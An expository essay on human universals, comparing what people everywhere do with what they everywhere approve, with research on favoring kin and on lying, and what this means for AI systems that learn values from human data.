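# What humans everywhere do, what they everywhere approve, and which of the two a value learner absorbs

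## Universal conduct and universal approval

Human universals are the features of culture, society, language, behavior and mind that observers have found among every people on record. Some are behaviors, such as favoring relatives, and others are judgments, such as the condemnation of murder. People everywhere also do things they condemn. This now matters in practice to the designers of value learners, systems that derive their goals or standards from data about people instead of handwritten rules, because a system that learns from what people do may end up with different standards from one that learns from what people approve.

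The best-known catalogue of universals comes from Donald Brown, an anthropologist at the University of California, Santa Barbara. In his retrospective *HUMAN UNIVERSALS (1991)*, Brown recalls that he was a typical relativist and took up the subject partly because he lost a bet with a colleague, who had claimed that some sex differences in sexual behavior are universal. His book *Human Universals* (1991) has a chapter that presents the list as an ethnography of an imaginary "Universal People". The list reached a much wider audience in 2002, when the psychologist Steven Pinker printed a slightly modified version in *The Blank Slate*.

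### Acts and rules on Brown's list

Brown's *Human Universals* (2002), the version that Pinker printed, lists several hundred short entries alphabetically. Three of them name conduct that many people would call wrong: "preference for own children and close kin (nepotism)", "language employed to misinform or mislead" and "reciprocity, negative (revenge, retaliation)". These are behavioral universals, ways of acting found in every society with adequate records, whether or not people there approve. Other entries, such as "murder proscribed", "stinginess, disapproval of" and "generosity admired", are endorsed norms, standards that people say should govern conduct and that they use to judge others.

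The list of universals includes "rape" and, on the next line, "rape proscribed". These entries are compatible because the first describes what some individuals do, perhaps only a few, and the second describes a rule the group holds. A table in the University of Wisconsin Extension's *LSC Family and Diversity Issues Supplement* (2015) draws the same distinction. It lists homicide and rape among the traits of some members of all populations, and rules against homicide and incest among the traits of all cultures. A universal behavior can therefore be rare. Every society has killers, but most people in every society never kill anyone.

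Brown's universals also include "discrepancies between speech, thought, and action", such as the mismatch between what people profess and what they do.

The list has no entry that condemns nepotism, lying or betrayal, and this absence matters as much for the present question as what the list includes. Some entries come close, such as "true and false distinguished", "promise" and "fairness (equity), concept of", but having the concept of a promise is different from condemning those who break one. The Human Journey's *211 Universal Human Traits*, a website's paraphrase of the "Universal People" chapter, includes the trait that individuals understand lying and watch for it in others, but this would be prudent even among people who saw nothing wrong with lying. Pinker's shorter 1994 summary, reproduced in a set of online notes titled *Universal People* (2004), has the same gap. It includes lying,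 misleading, favoring close kin and retaliation, but the only laws whose content it specifies are those against violence, rape and murder.

According to the headnote in the transcription *donald e. browns list of human universals*, Brown's 1991 list consists mainly of "surface" universals that ethnographers had noted, and it leaves out traits with even a few known exceptions. A norm against lying that held in all but a handful of societies would therefore not appear, so its absence does not show that some peoples are indifferent to lying. The transcription lists later additions separately, and these include "moral sentiments" and "stinginess, disapproval of", so the original version had even fewer entries about norms. People everywhere may well condemn nepotism, lying or betrayal, but that claim needs separate evidence.

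Even the norms that do appear are narrower than they look. Murder is by definition wrongful killing, so "murder proscribed" establishes only that every people treats some killings as wrong, not which ones. The Human Journey says that people proscribe violence and rape "in certain situations" and "profess to admire generosity". The word "profess" allows for people who praise generosity but don't share their food.

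### What counts as a universal, and how good the evidence is

Anthropologists distinguish etic features of a culture, which are present whether or not the people there have any idea of them, from emic features, which are part of the people's own conception of themselves. Brown (2004), in *Human universals, human nature & human culture*, explains the distinction by analogy with language. Grammar is an etic universal because every people's language has it, but not an emic one, because some peoples have no concept of grammar. Similarly, everyone has a blood type, but only some cultures attach a meaning to it, as in the Japanese beliefs that link blood type with compatibility in marriage. Brown thinks emic universals are probably much rarer than etic ones.

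Favoring kin could be an etic universal even if many people have no notion of "nepotism" as a fault, or even as a category. An outside observer who counted favors would record the practice in every village, but an interviewer who asked about nepotism might find that people didn't recognize the idea. Norms tend to be emic, since people who hold a norm can usually, though not always, say what it is. Speakers of a language, for example, can hear at once that a sentence is wrong without being able to state the rule it breaks.

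Brown also sorts universals by form:

- An absolute universal occurs among all peoples known to ethnography and history. Brown's opening examples, which include revenge and lying, belong here.
- A near universal has a few known or suspected exceptions. Fire making is one, because there are good reports of a very few peoples who used fire without knowing how to make it.
- A conditional universal is an if-then rule. If a culture prefers one hand over the other, it prefers the right.
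- A statistical universal turns up in unrelated societies more often than chance would allow. Many languages name the pupil of the eye after a little person, apparently because people see their own small reflection there.
- A universal pool is a limited set of options from which each society draws, as languages draw on a finite set of speech sounds.

Brown acknowledges that it is hard to know how far to trust any particular entry. Nobody can know conditions in every society, so every claim of universality rests on a sample, and in most cases the sampling has not been rigorous. The reports come from different observers, sometimes writing decades apart, and their descriptions are often imprecise. But he adds that evidence from even two societies can be highly suggestive if they differ enough. His example is 1930s footage of Australian prospectors meeting highland New Guineans whom no outsider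 had reached before. In the footage, the two groups share a good deal that neither could have borrowed from the other.

In the retrospective, Brown also concedes that he has not kept a growing list of newly claimed universals, that he would now rethink the entry for the Oedipus complex, and that researchers must guard against mistaking their own culture's habits for everyone's. He adds that existing studies of many peoples omit the details one would need. These omissions probably weaken claims about norms more than claims about acts. A fieldworker who lives in a village for a year will hardly miss that people lie, but has to ask whether they condemn lying, in whom, and toward whom, and many fieldworkers did not ask.

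### What most people do and what most people approve

Social psychologists make a related distinction within a single society. Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren (1990), in *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct*, complained that researchers used the word "norm" for two different things. A descriptive norm is what most people in a group do, or what others believe they do. An injunctive norm is what most people in the group approve or disapprove of. Descriptive norms influence conduct because if everyone does something, that is some evidence that it is sensible. Injunctive norms do so because people who do what everyone disapproves of can expect social sanctions. The two are easy to confuse because people often do what they approve of.

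Their first experiment, in a hospital parking garage, separated what people do from what people approve of. Drivers returned to find a handbill under the windshield wiper and no trash can nearby. The researchers alternated between a littered floor and a clean one in two-hour blocks. On the littered floor, 41 percent of drivers threw the handbill down, compared with 11 percent on the clean floor. The difference grew to 54 percent against 6 when an accomplice first drew attention to the floor by dropping a handbill in front of the driver. Society's disapproval of littering was the same in every condition, so the conditions differed only in the visible evidence of what other people had done there and how noticeable it was.

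The theory also predicted that a single piece of litter in a clean place would reduce littering by making the cleanliness more noticeable, but the evidence for this is weaker. In an amusement park, the littering rate fell from 18 percent with no litter to 10 percent with one handbill, a drop small enough that it could have been due to chance. FORRT's *Social Norms*, a teaching text on psychological research, describes a 2021 replication in which the state of the surroundings again mattered, but even one piece of litter could lead people to break the rule.

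A behavioral universal, such as rape, occurs in every society but need not be a descriptive norm, which is what most people in a society do. An individual may also disagree with an injunctive norm, which is what most people approve of. Capraro, Halpern and Perc (2022), in *From outcome-based to language-based preferences*, a review of experiments on moral choice, imagine a vegan who can buy a steak for $5 or a vegan meal for $10. She may believe that most people would find the steak the more appropriate purchase, and still buy the vegan meal because she thinks eating meat is wrong. Her present opinion may in turn differ from what one can call her reflective approval, which is the approval she would keep after learning the relevant facts and thinking the matter through, and which no survey measures directly.

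Setting practice against approval gives four combinations.

| | People approve | People do not approve |
|---|---|---|
| People do it | Sharing food | Rape |
| People rarely do it | Giving a kidney to a stranger | Incest between mother and son |

In the top row, "do it" means only that the act occurs in every society. Food sharing is a straightforward case of an act that people do and approve, since Brown lists both it and the admiration of generosity. Rape is the clearest example of a universal act that people condemn, though, as noted, the rule against it may cover only certain situations. Brown lists incest between mother and son as "unthinkable or tabooed", and cases are rare.

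The remaining cell, conduct that people everywhere approve of but rarely practise, is the hardest to fill from a catalogue of observed customs, because ethnographers seldom see such conduct. Kidney donation is a modern example, though not a universal one. Experiments show a milder gap between approval and practice. In the dictator game, one player receives a sum of money and decides how much to give to a second player, who has no say. Capraro and colleagues report that participants rated an equal split as the most socially appropriate choice, while an analysis of more than 3,500 dictators found that they gave an average of 30.8 percent, which is less than an equal split but well above nothing.

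### Three sources for a value learner

A designer might look first at behavior, such as purchases, clicks, routes driven, and money given or kept. Records of behavior are plentiful and do not depend on people being honest about their motives. But they include acts that people condemn, and the same values can produce different choices when the options change. Capraro and colleagues describe a dictator game in which the most common gift was $2.50. When the experimenter added the option of taking a dollar from the other player, the most common gift fell to nothing.

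Language models learn by predicting the next piece of a document, and the text they learn from contains both halves of Brown's list. A newspaper reports a revenge killing, a sermon condemns it, and a novel makes the reader hope that it succeeds. The amount of text about an act is also a poor guide to how often the act occurs, because people write more about murder than about uneventful days.

Stated judgments are people's explicit verdicts on acts, such as survey answers or labels of "wrong" and "acceptable". They come closest to measuring approval, but whose approval they measure depends on how the question is asked. In the study behind the dictator-game ratings, the experimenters paid participants for guessing the most common answer among the other participants, so the ratings measure the injunctive norm. Asking people what they themselves think is right measures something different, and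 their answers can vary with their role. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes a division and both get nothing if the other refuses it. In that game, 92 percent of proposers and 72 percent of responders said that offering half was the morally right thing to do.

### Three senses of "absorb"

A system can absorb a human value or vice in any of three senses. For example, a language model may represent the human habit of favoring relatives, so that when a manager in a story has to choose between a stranger and his nephew, it predicts that the nephew gets the job. It may endorse the habit in words, by answering that the manager did nothing wrong. Or it may act on the habit, by ranking the nephew's application higher when it screens job candidates.

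Representing a vice is not a defect. An anthropologist should be able to predict a feud, and a system must be able to recognize nepotism to warn people about it. A system can also endorse one thing and do another, as people do. Capraro and colleagues cite experiments in which some people who would have shared their money in a dictator game paid a dollar to avoid playing. Judged by their gifts alone, they would have seemed more willing to share than they were.

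Each sense therefore needs its own test. Having a model complete stories shows how it predicts people will act, and asking it what is right shows its stated moral judgments. Testing whether it favors the nephew requires giving it the applications, varying only the family name, and comparing the rankings.

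## Favoring relatives and friends

Brown lists nepotism among the human universals, but most favors to relatives break no rule. Nearly everyone expects a mother to pay her own daughter's school fees but not those of the girl next door. People condemn favoritism mainly when the helper's role calls for impartiality. Few people, for example, would defend a manager who hires his nephew over a better candidate. But even in such roles, there is only limited evidence that people everywhere condemn favoritism.

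### What people do for their own

*What We Owe to Family* (McManus, Kleiman-Weiner and Young, 2020) reviews earlier experiments on helping relatives. In one, by Burnstein, Crandall and Kitayama (1994), people were more willing to help someone in need the more closely that person was related to them. In another, on life-threatening situations, people more often said they would save a sibling who was to blame for the danger he was in than an acquaintance who was not. Adults were also less willing to report a brother than a stranger for a crime, even when the brother's guilt was clear.

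These experiments measured what people said they would do. Madsen and colleagues (2007) instead ran a cross-cultural experiment in which participants kept up an uncomfortable physical exercise to earn rewards for their relatives. Participants lasted longer when the reward went to a close relative than to a distant one.

Kurzban, DeScioli and Fein (2012) found that kinship affected what people said they would do but not how they judged it morally. People said they were more willing to kill one sibling to save five siblings than to kill one stranger to save five strangers, yet they judged the two killings equally impermissible.

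The evidence on wider groups is less direct. *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse, 2019) cites earlier studies in which researchers rated loyalty from ethnographic descriptions. Loyalty to the local community was at least moderate in 77 of 83 societies, and loyalty to the wider society in 60 of 84. Loyalty within ethnic groups reached the middle of its scale or higher in only 45 of 86. Favoritism seems to weaken as the group grows, although the scales may not match exactly. The ratings also do not separate what people do for their group from what they feel they ought to do.

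### Sixty societies on helping kin and group

Curry and colleagues mainly set out to test morality-as-cooperation, the theory that moral rules are solutions to problems of cooperation that recur wherever people live together. It predicts that people everywhere will approve of seven kinds of act: helping kin, helping one's group, reciprocating, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources and respecting property. Brown had already claimed that several moral ideas are universal, but the researchers point out that his book gives no data for these claims and treat them as hypotheses.

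The researchers used a standard sample of 60 societies, from six regions of the world, in the Human Relations Area Files, an archive of ethnographies. For each society, the archive holds at least 1,200 pages of reliable material, and at least one trained ethnographer who knew the language had stayed there for more than a year. The researchers extracted 3,460 paragraphs about ethics and norms, and coders recorded whether each showed that people there considered any of the seven acts morally good or bad.

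Two of the researchers coded everything. A third coder, who did not know the hypothesis, coded the 1,426 paragraphs that the first two had found relevant. Agreement was moderate, at 0.52 for helping kin and 0.47 for helping the group, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The three coders disagreed about whether a paragraph contained a verdict, but never about whether the verdict was favorable. They then discussed their differences until they agreed on every paragraph.

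Of the 962 verdicts in the paragraphs, 961 were favorable, including all 214 on helping kin and all 127 on helping the group. The one exception came from an ethnographer who wrote that the Chuuk, a Pacific island people, admire open theft because it shows that the thief is not intimidated by others. Seven other paragraphs describe the Chuuk as approving of respect for property.

Coders found approval of helping kin in 47 of the 60 societies and approval of helping the group in 44. In the others, they found neither approval nor disapproval. The researchers found more of the seven values in societies with more material in the archive, so thin records probably explain many of the gaps.

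The study also provides some of the evidence on betrayal that Brown's list lacks, because its coders counted condemnation of neglect as approval of help. Among the Amhara of Ethiopia, for example, ethnographers reported that "flouting kinship obligation is regarded as a shameful deviation".

The near-perfect count is weaker evidence about favoritism than it looks. The codebook's examples of helping family include being a loving mother and caring for a frail relative, but also siding with family in a dispute and giving relatives preferential treatment. The published totals do not separate these, so all 214 verdicts could in principle concern care that no one would call nepotism. A mere mention of "family loyalty" was also enough to count as approval.

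The codebook's examples of fairness include dividing the spoils of a joint enterprise impartially "as opposed to showing favoritism". If villagers criticized a chief for giving his brothers the best share, a coder could therefore have recorded this as praise for fairness, not as disapproval of helping kin. Fairness was the rarest of the seven values, with 17 paragraphs from nine societies, but the coders used a strict definition that left out much general praise for sharing.

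Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024), in *Moral universals*, extended the survey to all 256 societies in the archive by using software to count words. They started with lists of virtue and vice words for each of the seven values, added suggestions from five colleagues, and expanded the lists with a database of related English words. Two of them removed false matches by hand, such as synonyms for male genitalia that the word "member" had brought in. They again found most of the seven values in most societies, across all regions. The software's results for the original 60 societies agreed with the hand coding closely enough that they considered the method validated.

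This is useful support, though weaker than it may appear from the number of societies. A word count shows that an ethnographer wrote about family duty, but it can easily miss whether the people described praised, resented or ignored it. The replication is also not independent, since Curry worked on both studies and both rely on the same archive.

### The friend who hit a pedestrian

People who approve of helping friends and family may not approve when the help harms someone else. In 1951 the American sociologists Samuel Stouffer and Jackson Toby published a set of dilemmas about such cases. In one, as worded in Management Issues' *Did the Pedestrian Die?*, the respondent is riding in a car driven by a close friend, who hits a pedestrian. The friend was going at least 35 miles per hour in a 20 mile per hour zone, and there were no witnesses. His lawyer says that if the passenger testifies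 under oath that he was going 20, it may save him from serious consequences.

Respondents first say whether the friend has a definite right, some right or no right to expect this protection, and then whether they would give it.

Trompenaars (1997), in *Riding the Waves of Culture*, a book for international managers, reports answers from 31 countries. He calls people who put the general rule first universalists and people who put the relationship first particularists. He counts as universalists both those who said the friend had no right to the false testimony and those who granted some right but would refuse to testify. Their share ranged from 97 percent in Switzerland to 32 percent in Venezuela, with Nepal at 36 and South Korea at 37. Universalists were a majority in 26 of the 31 countries.

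Trompenaars found in his workshops that universalists felt less obliged to help the friend as the pedestrian's injuries grew worse, because a serious accident showed why the law mattered, while particularists felt more obliged, because the friend was in deeper trouble. When a British participant among a group of French managers asked how badly the pedestrian was hurt, a Frenchwoman agreed that this was the crucial question and said that if the pedestrian was dead, her friend had an absolute right to her support.

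Answers about one situation don't show that some nations condemn favoritism and others approve of it. Trompenaars also asked about two other situations. In one, a newspaper critic has to review a bad restaurant in which a close friend has invested all her savings. In the other, a doctor who works for an insurance company examines a close friend and has small doubts about his health. The table gives the percentage of universalist answers in six countries.

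| Country | Car accident | Restaurant review | Insurance doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | 97 | 71 | 68 |
| United States | 93 | 66 | 57 |
| Czech Republic | 83 | 49 | 24 |
| Japan | 68 | 55 | 64 |
| China | 47 | 50 | 57 |
| South Korea | 37 | 45 | 44 |

Americans and Chinese were 46 points apart on the car accident but level on the insurance doctor. Czech respondents were strict about perjury, but three-quarters of them gave the doctor's friend priority. Switzerland and South Korea stayed near opposite ends of the range, so the national differences are not just noise. But how strict people are evidently depends on what the rule protects as well as on where they live. Trompenaars suggests that Japanese and Indonesian respondents turned strict in the insurance case because it pitted loyalty to a company against loyalty to a friend outside it.

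The samples are a larger problem. Global IQ's *Fons Trompenaars' Seven Cultural Dimensions* describes the respondents as managers, and managers in international business don't represent the general population of Venezuela or Nepal. Their answers may also have changed in the three decades since. The question was also hypothetical. Some who said they would refuse to lie might lie for a real friend, and some who said they would lie might lose their nerve under oath.

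Respondents who said that the friend had no right to false testimony, but that they would give it anyway, count as universalists. This group matters most here because they condemn favoritism but say they would practice it. The published percentages combine them with the other universalists, so they don't show how many there were.

The remaining respondents all thought the friend had at least some right to the favor. In Venezuela they made up 68 percent of respondents, so most Venezuelan respondents did not regard lying for the friend as a lapse from their own standards.

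### A cousin, a stranger and a professor

The philosopher Peter Singer argues that people should value strangers and loved ones much more equally than they do, and he gives 40 percent of his income to strangers through effective charities. When his mother developed Alzheimer's disease, he spent more on her care than his own arguments allowed. He remarked that perhaps "it is different when it's your mother". McManus and colleagues use his case to ask how people would have judged him if he had kept to his principles and not paid for the extra care.

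Their experiments used stories about everyday favors. In one, John sees a new tenant moving in down the hall and helps carry her furniture. In some versions she is a stranger, and in others she is a cousin he has not seen or spoken to in years. The researchers described the relatives as long out of touch so that participants would not assume John was repaying past kindness.

In the first study, 209 US residents rated characters like John from 1 (extremely bad) to 7 (extremely good). When only one person needed help, characters who helped a stranger scored slightly higher than those who helped a relative (6.27 against 6.07). When a stranger and a relative both needed help and the character could help only one, those who chose the relative scored higher than those who chose the stranger (5.35 against 4.91). This last difference was about 0.38 standard deviations, a small to moderate effect.

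The reversal appeared in all five studies. People who chose a relative over a stranger in an ordinary situation were rated better than people who did the opposite, by 0.35 to 0.64 standard deviations. The extra credit for helping a stranger when nobody else needed help was less reliable. It was clear in the first two studies but not in the everyday situations of the other three, though it reappeared when the researchers pooled the results.

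Three of the studies included characters who helped nobody, such as John, who stayed in his apartment playing video games. Participants judged him more harshly if the person he ignored was his cousin. They also judged him more harshly than a version of John who helped someone else instead of his cousin, which suggests that they gave some credit for any help at all.

About half of the 388 participants in the fifth study read stories in which the helper's role required impartiality. In one story, a professor named Debbie gets emails from two students who want to talk about graduate school on their only day off. One student is a stranger and the other is her cousin's daughter. Debbie arranges to meet just one of them.

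Participants rated professors and others in impartial roles higher for choosing the stranger (4.65) than for choosing the relative (4.30). Those who read about ordinary situations had done the opposite, giving 4.56 for choosing the stranger and 5.33 for choosing the relative. The stories were different, so the scores aren't closely comparable, but they suggest that an impartial role barely changes the rating for helping a stranger and lowers the rating for helping family by about one point.

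Even so, 4.30 is above the scale's midpoint of 4, which meant neither bad nor good. Participants thought less of Debbie when she favored her cousin's daughter than when she did not, but on average they did not rate her as bad. The favor was a meeting over coffee, and they might well have been harsher if she had given the girl a scholarship that another student deserved.

The researchers also checked whether participants were simply rewarding normal behavior. They asked about the descriptive norm, meaning how likely the average person would be to act as the character had. After the researchers accounted for these answers, participants' sense of whether the character had met an obligation still explained more of the moral ratings than anything else measured.

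A value learner trained only on judgments of neighbors like John might well conclude that good people put family first, and would then misjudge Debbie. To judge both correctly, it needs to know what role the helper holds and whom the helper owes duties to in that role. A record of only who helped whom leaves this out.

All the participants lived in the United States. McManus and colleagues expect that elsewhere the preference for family in ordinary situations might be larger, and the preference for impartiality in official roles might shrink or vanish. If the preference for impartiality vanished, people there would not condemn nepotism.

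### Loyalty against impartiality

None of these studies measured views on nepotism itself across many countries, for example on whether an official may give his brother a post. The nearest evidence comes from the questions about the restaurant critic and the insurance doctor, who both have professional duties to people other than their friend. In 10 of the 31 countries where Trompenaars reports answers on the doctor, fewer than half of respondents were universalists. In Serbia 20 percent were, so about four in five thought the friend had at least some right to a kinder medical report. The respondents were managers judging favors to friends, and people may judge favors to relatives differently. But the figures are evidence against the idea that most people in every country condemn favoritism in a professional role.

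Surveys about bribery also would not show whether people approve of favoring relatives, because a bribe is a payment for a favor and a relative may get the favor without paying. An official might be as disgusted by the idea of refusing his brother a post as by the idea of selling one.

This official believes it is wrong to desert relatives and friends, and also wrong to use a public role for private ends. He can usually follow both norms, because he helps his brother with his own money and time. But when he controls something that belongs to others, such as a job or a grade, the first norm requires him to favor his brother and the second forbids it.

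Each side can then see the other as untrustworthy. According to Trompenaars, universalists regard lying for a friend as corrupt and ask what would happen to society if everyone did it. Particularists may answer that a corrupt elite can use the law as a weapon, and that personal ties keep many people honest. The American experiments found both standards within one population. Participants trusted a neighbor less if he passed over his cousin for a stranger, but trusted a professor less if she favored her cousin over a stranger.

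Curry and colleagues suggest a general way to resolve such conflicts. Their theory predicts that people will condemn a cooperative act only when it comes at the expense of a larger form of cooperation, as when thieves loyally help one another rob a bank. On this view, nepotism is wrong because it damages a university or a civil service, which is a larger cooperative enterprise than a family.

In a comment published with the study, the psychologists Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban object that people's moral judgments often don't favor the option with the larger benefit. Most people reject killing one person to save five, for example. They add that people tend to favor whichever rule of fairness benefits them. In one experiment, one player did three times as much work as the other. The player who did more work thought it fairer to divide the earnings by work done, and the other thought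 it fairer to divide them equally. If people judge favoritism in the same way, whether they call the hiring of a nephew loyalty or nepotism will depend on whether it helps or hurts them.

People can also profess impartiality without practicing it. Trompenaars tells of an oil company whose head office required its Venezuelan laboratory to grade every job on a standard scale. The local managers applauded the presentation, but after lunch they explained that six of them met each year and decided whom to promote. The personnel department then wrote job descriptions to fit their decisions, knowing in advance what the scores would be. The company's files would have shown an impartial procedure, though nothing in the story suggests that the people promoted were relatives or undeserving.

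Approval of helping one's family and group is probably the universal part of all this. Curry and colleagues found no society that regarded either as bad, and the experiments on helping relatives fit that approval. Societies differ in which duty gives way when the two conflict. Curry and colleagues could not measure this in their study of 60 societies, but they had the impression that family came before the group in some and after it in others. They noticed 18 paragraphs in their material in which two of the seven values conflicted, and half of these involved a conflict between family and group.

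The ranking can also vary within a single tradition. The philosopher David Wong, in another comment on the study, notes that Confucius thought a son should not report his father for stealing a sheep. Xunzi, a later Confucian, taught that a son should follow righteousness rather than his father when the two conflict.

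## Lying

Brown's list of universals includes the use of language to mislead but no rule against it. Other researchers have used diaries and games in which lying pays to measure how much people lie. They have also asked people which lies are wrong. Most people lie less than they profitably could, and most think some lies are right.

### Lies per day

DePaulo, Kashy and colleagues (1996), in *Lying in Everyday Life*, asked 77 college students and 70 people from the local community to write down every lie they told for a week. Any intentional attempt to mislead counted, even a nonverbal one, but answering "fine" to "How are you?" did not. Participants embarrassed by a lie could write "rather not say" instead of the details, so that the researchers could still count it.

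The students recorded an average of 1.96 lies a day and the community members 0.97. The students told about one lie in every three social interactions, and the community members about one in every five. Only one student and six community members recorded no lies during the week.

These figures gave rise to the common claim that people lie once or twice a day. *The Prevalence of Lying in America* (Serota, Levine and Boster, 2010) tested the claim on a much larger sample. In an online survey that also covered household products, 1,000 American adults reported how many lies they had told in the past 24 hours. The average was 1.65, in line with the diaries. But 59.9 percent of respondents reported no lies, while 5.3 percent reported half of all the lies, including one person who reported 53.

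The average describes few people. Fewer than a quarter of respondents reported one or two lies, and the median was zero. Excluding the 53 heaviest liars lowers the average to about 0.9.

Whether most people lie depends on whether one counts by the day or by the week. Almost everyone lied during the seven days the diaries covered, but the survey covered only one day, and someone who lies twice a week will tell no lies on most days. Serota and colleagues reanalyzed the student diaries and found that the most frequent liars, 9 percent of the students, told 26 percent of the lies. Lying was much more concentrated in the survey, perhaps partly because some of its heavy liars were having an unusual day.

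*From vulnerability to duplicity* (2025) found a similar pattern. Participants reported an average of 2.89 white lies and 0.69 big lies a day, and most people told only a few. Differences between countries are harder to interpret. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, reports that only 24.4 percent of a British sample said they told no lies on a typical day. The American survey had asked about the previous 24 hours, and people may well answer differently about a typical day, so the real difference may be smaller than it appears.

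All of these numbers depend on people reporting their own lies honestly. Serota and Levine (2014) cite research in which self-reported lying correlated with other measures of lying. But the correlation can be weak. In the 2025 data, the big lies people reported had a correlation of only about 0.15 with their cheating on a word puzzle. The diaries and surveys are probably better evidence of how unevenly lying is spread among people than of exactly how often people lie.

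### A die that only one person sees

Experimenters can measure lying without asking anyone to confess. In a method introduced by the economists Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi, each participant rolls a die in private and reports the result, which sets the payment. Nobody can prove that any one report is false, but the experimenter knows how often each number should come up. If the group reports the well-paid numbers more often than chance can plausibly explain, some people lied.

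Gächter and Schulz (2016), in *Intrinsic Honesty and the Prevalence of Rule Violations across Societies*, used a version of the die-roll task in which participants roll twice and must report the first roll. Reporting a one earns one unit of money, a two earns two, and so on up to five, but a six earns nothing. The second roll gives participants an excuse for lying, because someone who reports the better of the two can think, "I did roll that number."

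The table shows what 360 people would claim on average if all were honest, and what they would claim if all reported the better roll. The last column is for an invented group, used to illustrate the method.

| Units claimed | All honest | All report the better roll | Invented group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (rolled a six) | 60 | 10 | 30 |
| 1 | 60 | 30 | 40 |
| 2 | 60 | 50 | 50 |
| 3 | 60 | 70 | 55 |
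| 4 | 60 | 90 | 65 |
| 5 | 60 | 110 | 120 |
| Average claim | 2.50 | 3.47 | 3.24 |

In the invented group, 30 people reported a six, which paid nothing, so they were almost certainly honest. Since only about one person in six rolls a six, those 30 imply that about 180 people, half the group, would have reported honestly whatever they rolled.

At the other end, 120 people claimed five units, 60 more than chance would produce. The number who would claim five whatever they rolled must be a little higher than 60, because one in six of them really did roll a five. Multiplying 60 by 6/5 corrects for this and gives 72 people, or 20 percent. The remaining 108 neither told the truth every time nor lied as much as they could. The experimenter can estimate these numbers without knowing whether any particular person lied.

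Gächter and Schulz ran the experiment with 2,568 students in 23 countries. By the same calculations, an average of 49 percent were fully honest and 16 percent claimed the maximum regardless of their roll. The average claim ranged from 2.96 units in the most honest country to 3.96 in the least honest, with a mean of 3.32. Students in every country claimed more than honest people would have, but even where claims were highest, they passed up about two-fifths of what they could have gained by lying.

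The researchers also compared these results with an index of corruption, tax evasion and political fraud, based on data from at least eight years earlier. Students claimed an average of 3.53 units in countries where such violations were more common than the world average, and 3.17 in the others. Countries with more violations had fewer fully honest students, but not more who claimed the maximum. The estimates for individual countries are rough because, with about 112 students per country, one more person admitting to a six would raise the estimated share of honest students by about five percentage points.

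Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond (2019), in *Preferences for Truth-telling*, combined 90 experimental studies of this general kind, covering more than 44,000 people in 47 countries, including children, bankers and nuns as well as students. To compare games with different payments, they set the average payment for honest reporting at 0 and the highest possible payment at 1. The average report was 0.234, so people gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying.

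In a typical game with a top payment of $1, participants took home 62 cents. An honest group would have made about 50 cents, so lying earned them about 12 of the 50 extra cents they could have gained.

People lied hardly any more when they stood to gain more. The most they could gain by misreporting ranged from a few cents to $50, and Abeler and colleagues found that each extra dollar changed the average report by less than 0.01 on their scale. People also didn't learn to lie more when they repeated the task. In most of the studies the money came from the experimenter, but people behaved much the same when it came from another participant, as it did in nearly a dozen studies.

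How much people lie depends on the task. *The Effects of Extrinsic Values on Unethical Decision Making and Behaviour* cites a meta-analysis in which people lied more about die rolls than in the matrix task, where they report how many puzzles they have solved. The three-quarters figure is therefore not fixed, and people may give up more or less of the gain when they lie about something other than luck.

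### Why people hold back

Abeler and colleagues ran further experiments, with more than 1,600 participants, to find out why people pass up the money. In one, participants drew from an urn of high-paying and low-paying outcomes. When they raised the share of high-paying draws from 10 to 60 percent, the share of people who lied to get the higher payment rose by almost 30 percentage points. A high claim is less suspicious when most honest people would make one too, so this result suggests that people avoid lying at least partly because they don't want to look dishonest.

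In another experiment, a computer made the draw, so the researchers could see afterward who had lied. People lied less, even though the procedure kept them anonymous. Abeler and colleagues conclude that people want both to be honest and to be seen as honest. Of the many explanations they tested, only those combining these two motives fit all the results.

They also tested whether people copy one another by shifting participants' beliefs about how often others claimed the high payment. A shift of more than 20 percentage points made no significant difference to what participants claimed. This is hard to reconcile with Gächter and Schulz's suggestion that people judge how much dishonesty they can justify by how much they see around them. Both could be right if people learn what is excusable over years of growing up somewhere, and not from one report about strangers in a laboratory. But the comparison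 between countries is only a correlation, and honest citizens may also make institutions less corrupt.

### Which lies people condemn

Serota and colleagues write that virtually all human cultures have some prohibition against lying, but they mention this only as background and offer no data. They also cite the philosopher Sissela Bok, who argues that lying, unlike telling the truth, needs a justification. Such a rule allows exceptions, and several researchers have tried to find out which ones people accept.

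Emma Levine, a behavioral scientist at the University of Chicago, argues that people accept a lie when it prevents unnecessary harm, meaning that the truth would hurt and the person could not learn from it or use it. In one experiment in Levine (2022), *Community standards of deception*, an employee asks a manager about a reorganization, and the manager already knows that the employee will lose his job. According to a summary by Chicago Booth, Levine's business school, just under 23 percent of participants thought it acceptable for the manager to lie. The share rose to 52 percent when the employee was getting married the next day.

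Levine identified eight situations in which most people accept lying. In four, the listener is emotionally fragile, is near death, would only be confused by the truth, or needs to concentrate on something important. In the other four, the lie spares someone public embarrassment, concerns a trivial matter, concerns a matter of taste, or hides something the listener cannot change.

People also wanted others to lie to them in such cases. One participant would rather hear that a beloved dog had died peacefully in its sleep than that a careless driver had killed it. Another wanted friends to be honest about an outfit at home but not at the bar, where it was too late to change.

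Children seem to make a similar distinction. *Face Culture and Prosocial Value Conflict* (2026) describes an experiment in which a woman with a red mark on her nose, about to be photographed, asked children whether she looked all right. Most children told her the truth when they realized it would help her.

Levine and Schweitzer (2014), in *Are liars ethical?*, found that participants judged people who lied to help others to be more moral than honest people. In *Selective (dis)honesty* (2025), participants rated someone who softened feedback for sensitive people as more moral than someone who was always honest, but they preferred the honest person when choosing who would give them feedback. This fits Levine's account, since people can usually use feedback. Levine says that kind lies can make people trust the liar's good intentions more, but that any lie makes them less likely to believe what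 the liar tells them later.

*When Honesty Meets Modesty* (2026), a paper on how children judge lies about achievements, cites evidence that children can reliably tell lies from truth by the age of four and think better of people who tell the truth. Which lies they learn to excuse depends partly on local convention. *The influence of mutually beneficial and self-beneficial situations on the lying behavior* (2025), a study of Chinese preschoolers, notes that people generally look down on selfish lies but accept lies told for the good of a group in some social settings. It also cites research in which Canadian children rated such lies negatively.

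Trompenaars found wide differences between countries on the question about the friend who hit a pedestrian, which is also a question about lying. Anyone who believes that the friend has a definite right to the false testimony regards the lie as a duty, and would presumably condemn a passenger who told the truth. But this cross-cultural evidence comes largely from managers and children. It shows that people disagree about particular lies, but it doesn't establish which exceptions to the rule against lying, if any, are universal.

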